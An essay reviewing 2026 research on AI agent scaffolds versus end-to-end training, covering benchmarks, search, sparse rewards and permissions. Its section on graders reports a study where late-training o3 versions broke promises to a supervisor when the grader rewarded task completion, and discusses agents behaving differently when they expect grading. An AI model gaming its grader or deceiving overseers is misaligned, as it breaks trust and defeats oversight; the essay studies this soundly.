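In most of the older fields, neural networks replaced single stages of the pipeline before anyone replaced the whole system. Agents that operate screens are now at a similar point. *OmegaUse* (2026) repeats the argument that separate components accumulate errors and need extensive hand engineering, but several strong recent systems still use them.

*Online Dense Reinforcement Learning with Planning-Grounding Agent for UI Navigation* (Duan, Gatmiry and colleagues, 2026) describes an Apple system with two models. One plans the next step, such as tapping the search button, and the other finds the button's coordinates. The team trained the planner by reinforcement learning on virtual iPhones and left the other model frozen, because finding a button is a much more predictable task that imitation teaches well. On Android phones, which were not used in the reinforcement learning,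 the system succeeded nearly seven times as often as a version trained only by imitation.

In *Planner Matters!*, Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared a single model with a team of three models, one each to plan, act and manage memory. They trained only the planner in the team. The table gives average success on nine groups of web tasks for two small models.

| Version | 3 billion weights | 7 billion weights |
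|---|---|---|
| Single model | 7.9% | 12.5% |
| Single model, with reinforcement learning | 21.1% | 26.1% |
| Team of three | 12.4% | 27.4% |
| Team of three, with reinforcement learning for the planner | 24.0% | 35.1% |

The team scored higher at both sizes, but it ran several models at every step, and its memory held summaries of earlier successes on four of the websites in the test. On those four, the larger trained team led the trained single model by 9 to 22 points. On the other five groups of tasks, it ranged from one point behind to ten ahead.

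Yang and colleagues provide the main evidence for joint training. When they gave an existing screen-operating model a tool for running code, its success rate fell from about 34% to 32%, because it had not been trained to choose between running code and clicking. They then trained other models on recordings that mixed the two, which raised success rates by about a third compared with the same models without this training. After reinforcement learning, their best model reached 66.4%. The gap between 32% and 66.4% overstates the effect of training because the two figures come from different base models.

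The prediction of hybrids has clearly come true, but it was easy to satisfy because a designer can always keep one part as it is. Neither Duan's team nor Yang's trained both designs from the same model on the same data, which would show whether the separate parts are worth keeping.

### Which parts of the scaffold go

The older cases also suggest that agent scaffolds will lose their fixed planning routines before they lose the programs that run tests. Networks replaced hand-chosen features and parse trees early, and these contained people's guesses about how to do a task. Contact lists and database lookups lasted because they supplied new facts, and bundle adjustment lasted because it supplied an exact calculation. A fixed planning routine is likewise a guess about how to work, while running tests supplies facts the model can't know in advance.

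Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this fairly directly in *Beyond the Model*. They started with mini-SWE-agent, a scaffold that gives the model little more than a command line, and added one part at a time. The task was to write a complete program that behaves like an existing one. The table shows the change in percentage points from starting scores of 42.9 for Qwen3.7-Max and 45.1 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

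| Part added | Qwen3.7-Max | DeepSeek-V4-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Subagents designed for this task | +5.9 | +4.5 |
| Tools for reading, editing and finding files | +4.6 | +3.5 |
| A to-do list for planning | Small gain | Small gain |
| General subagents | Loss | Loss |
| Automatic shortening of the history | −4.9 | −3.9 |
| Everything together | +7.4 | +6.2 |

The planning list had little effect, as the older cases would suggest. Shortening the history, which follows a programmer's rule about what the model can safely forget, hurt performance. Subagents, which are separate runs of the model with their own instructions, fit the prediction less well. General roles, such as architecture design and test generation, lowered the score, but three roles written for this task raised it more than anything else. Two of them study the existing program and compare its behaviour with the new one's, so they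 collect facts, but they also follow a person's idea of how to do the job.

A second test went against the prediction. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) compared a simple loop with two scaffolds that plan first, using five models on questions that require web searches and file reading. Starace had publicly predicted that stronger models would depend less on the scaffold. On the harder questions, however, the choice of scaffold changed the score of Claude Opus 4.7, the strongest Anthropic model in the test, by 28 points, with the planning scaffolds ahead. That figure excludes attempts spoiled by a software fault, and counting them as failures reduces the difference to 14 points.

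The simple loop also had different web tools from the other two scaffolds, so planning may not explain the whole gap. Both Starace and Hu's team ran the models with their reasoning mode off, so the models could not work through a problem at length before acting. This removed much of the planning the models had learned in training, which favoured planning in the scaffold.

Whether better models need less scaffold seems to depend on the task. In bug-fixing tests by Hu and colleagues, OpenCode, a full-featured scaffold, beat mini-SWE-agent by about 6 points with the weakest Qwen model and by 2.7 with the strongest. On larger, more open-ended programming tasks, only the stronger models benefited consistently from OpenCode. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) reports that, for three models in three scaffolds, the scaffold explained 0.3% of the variation in success, the model 2.7% and the task 32%. The scaffold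 had a larger effect on cost than on success, and one model used twice as many tokens (word fragments) per solved task in mini-SWE-agent as in another scaffold.

*Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) tested agents on long chains of requests for the same software project. With each of four models, none of the three richer scaffolds completed more chains than mini-SWE-agent, and the weakest combination of scaffold and model had a completion rate 29 points lower.

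Other comparisons find that changing the scaffold has a large effect. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) cites a bug-fixing test in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 fell from 68% to 34% when researchers moved it from a scaffold for software work to a general one. These results are compatible, because an unsuitable scaffold can make a good model perform much worse even if, on bug fixing, an elaborate scaffold adds little to a simple one that works. We would expect roughly this pattern if the model has learned the working methods that designers once built into scaffolds but still needs a usable connection to its tools.

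### Search and checks

Go and chess programs kept search after learning had replaced almost everything else, so agents should keep it too. In *SWE-TRACE* (2026), a trained coding agent with 30 billion weights solved 63.5% of problems, and adding guided search at run time raised that to 71.2%. The version with 4 billion weights gained less than two percentage points, perhaps because search helps only if the model produces some good candidates.

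Toby Ord, in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, estimates from OpenAI's published results that using 100 times more computation when a model is used brings the same gain as 10,000 times more reinforcement learning. Most of that computation goes into longer reasoning, which doesn't always involve comparing candidates, as search does. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* replies that the data are limited and that the cost of reaching a given level of ability falls quickly. Both points are fair, but falling costs also make it cheaper to try more candidates, so they give developers no reason to abandon search.

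The evidence that separate checks will last is weaker. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of the source code of eleven coding agents, offers the intuition that after a few basic tools, further work on the scaffold improves safety and ease of use rather than task completion. Benchmarks mostly count completed tasks, so they would not show the value of a check that stops an agent from deleting a customer's files. Waymo's validation layer is the best precedent, but its benefit is also unproven.

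### Where agents differ from the older cases

A speech recogniser turns a recording into text, and a translator turns one sentence into another, but each action an agent takes changes what it has to deal with next. Jesse Hu gives the example of an unexpected pop-up window. An agent that has never met one may respond badly and end up somewhere even less familiar. Still, networks have learned driving and board games, where actions also change what comes next. Sang and colleagues add that text can represent almost any situation, action or goal, so one model can practise on many kinds of task. Text gives these tasks a common format but does less to address their variety. Unlike a Go program, which always plays Go, an agent may be asked to do something that nobody included in training.

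Long tasks also leave few recordings to learn from. A company may keep a finished report but not the searches, dead ends and decisions that produced it. Reinforcement learning reduces the problem because the model generates its own attempts, as AlphaGo Zero did, but most agents still need examples to start from. Yang and colleagues first ran another company's model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, on their tasks and kept about 31,000 successful samples out of 83,000. Duan's team had recordings of people using phones but no record of their reasons, so they used Google's Gemini to write plausible ones.

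### One reward after thousands of steps

An agent may learn only at the end of a long task whether it succeeded. If its chance of success is p, the result provides on average

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

bits of information. Suppose the task takes 2,000 steps and the model writes 500 tokens at each step. With even odds of success, the result is worth one bit, or 0.0005 bits per step. If the model succeeds only 1% of the time, the result is worth 0.08 bits, or 0.00004 per step.

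Oxford AIGI's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025) estimates that learning to predict text provides about 3 bits of information per token for most of training. At that rate, 500 tokens would provide about 1,500 bits, three million times as much as one step of the agent's task when the agent is equally likely to succeed or fail.

These figures are upper limits on how much a model could learn, so the actual amount may be lower. Oxford AIGI also notes that knowing whether a task succeeded is usually more useful than knowing the exact wording of a hasty comment on a discussion board. Reinforcement learning starts from a model that has already learned a lot from text, so this training may only have to make good behaviour more common.

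Developers can also give agents feedback during a task. In Duan and colleagues' system, a language model labels each step as a success, a failure, or unnecessary because the task is already finished. Three possible labels provide at most 1.6 bits per step, about 3,000 times as much as a single result at the end. Agents trained with both step rewards and a final reward did better than agents trained with only the final one. However, step rewards also favored prolonging a task to collect more of them, so the team reduced the value of later step rewards but not of the final reward.

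### Actions, tools and permissions

Agents can do things that nobody can undo, such as sending an email or paying a bill, whereas someone can usually correct a wrong word in a transcript before it causes harm. In training, agents can practise on copies. Duan's team ran 512 virtual phones at once and returned each to a saved state in about ten seconds. But a copy does not include the person who receives the email, and real use has no saved state to return to. The risk of irreversible actions therefore does little to prevent end-to-end training, but it is a strong reason to keep a check between the model's decision and the action.

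Customer databases, payment systems and rules about who may approve a refund can be parts of a scaffold, but they are not processing stages, and they exist whether or not an agent uses them. Training cannot teach a model tomorrow's account balance, and a model that has learned a permission rule can still break it. Sang and colleagues accept this, and expect the software around the model to stop compensating for the model's weaknesses and to concentrate on identity, access, data rules and records of what agents did. Their prediction therefore applies only to the planning, routing and memory steps.

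Unlike a phrase table, which could not improve itself, an agent can rewrite its own scaffold, which is mostly prompts and ordinary code. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes Live-SWE-agent, which starts with a minimal scaffold and edits and extends it while solving a problem. *Harness Engineering* cites another system that began with only a command line, revised its scaffold automatically and reached 71.9% on a standard bug-fixing test. The very simple, hand-designed mini-SWE-agent reportedly scores about 74% on the same test, so automatic revision has not clearly beaten simple design by hand.

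Models could replace hand-written scaffolds with ones they write themselves, an outcome the older fields did not have. Sutton's lesson would still hold, because a general method would have replaced human design. Engineers would also keep a set of instructions they can read and edit, which they lost in speech recognition.

### When the model learns what its grader rewards

Most of the work agents do has no agreed, easily computed score. A program can test whether code runs, but the quality of a research report depends on qualities such as insight, which Sang and colleagues call inherently difficult to turn into a reward. Developers can use another language model to grade the work, but the agent will then learn to produce what that model scores highly. Translation had a mild version of this problem when systems trained on automatic scores beat others on those scores but disappointed human readers.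 The problem is more serious in agents because a capable model can learn about the grading and change its behavior depending on what it predicts the grader will reward.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, tested for this in versions of OpenAI's o3 from one run of reinforcement learning without safety training. They made two copies of each version and trained each copy on a different set of thousands of invented documents. In one set, the grader rewarded completing the task at all costs, while OpenAI's leaders wanted honesty. In the other, the grader rewarded honesty, while the leaders wanted the task completed at all costs. Each copy then faced a programming task that it could complete only by breaking a promise to its supervisor.

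| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded completion | Broke it when the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 percentage points to 78. In both conditions the documents put the grader in conflict with the company's leaders, so the late version mostly followed the grader. Tests of neutral programming habits, such as which quotation marks to use, showed a similar average trend across 14 sets of tasks.

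The experiment used unfinished versions of one model, and safety training might have changed the result. The invented documents may also have affected the models in ways the researchers did not intend. But the finding matters for the comparison with older fields, because more training on whole tasks is what would replace the scaffold. A speech recogniser that learns from a flawed score makes the same kinds of mistake in testing and in use, whereas an agent of the kind Højmark and colleagues describe could do well whenever it expects grading and do something else when it doesn't. That strengthens the case for separate checks, but if developers make a check part of the reward, it becomes another grader the model can learn to satisfy.

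### Fast progress with an unclear cause

Agents have improved quickly despite these difficulties. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) reports that the SWE-agent scaffold solved 49.0% of problems on a bug-fixing test with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 73.2% with the later Claude Opus 4. The scaffold stayed the same, so the gain came from the newer model.

The cause of progress is harder to identify in open-ended work. The Remote Labor Index (Mazeika et al., October 2025) tests agents on real freelance projects and measures how often their work is at least as good as a professional's. The best agent at the time scored 2.5%, which Jesse Hu compared to the state of self-driving cars in 2015. Newer models have since replaced the ones tested.

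The index measures finished work, so a higher score doesn't show how much of the improvement came from training and how much from the scaffold. Models, tools and the amount of computation used at run time can all change between results. Separating the effects of training and the scaffold would require running the older model in the newer scaffold and the newer model in the older one, with the same amount of computation. Even then, the two effects might not sum to the total improvement. *SciWorkBench* (2026) ran four models on scientific tasks in two scaffolds and found that the same scaffold helped some models and hurt others. Developers increasingly train a model inside the scaffold they will sell with it, which makes the two effects even harder to separate.
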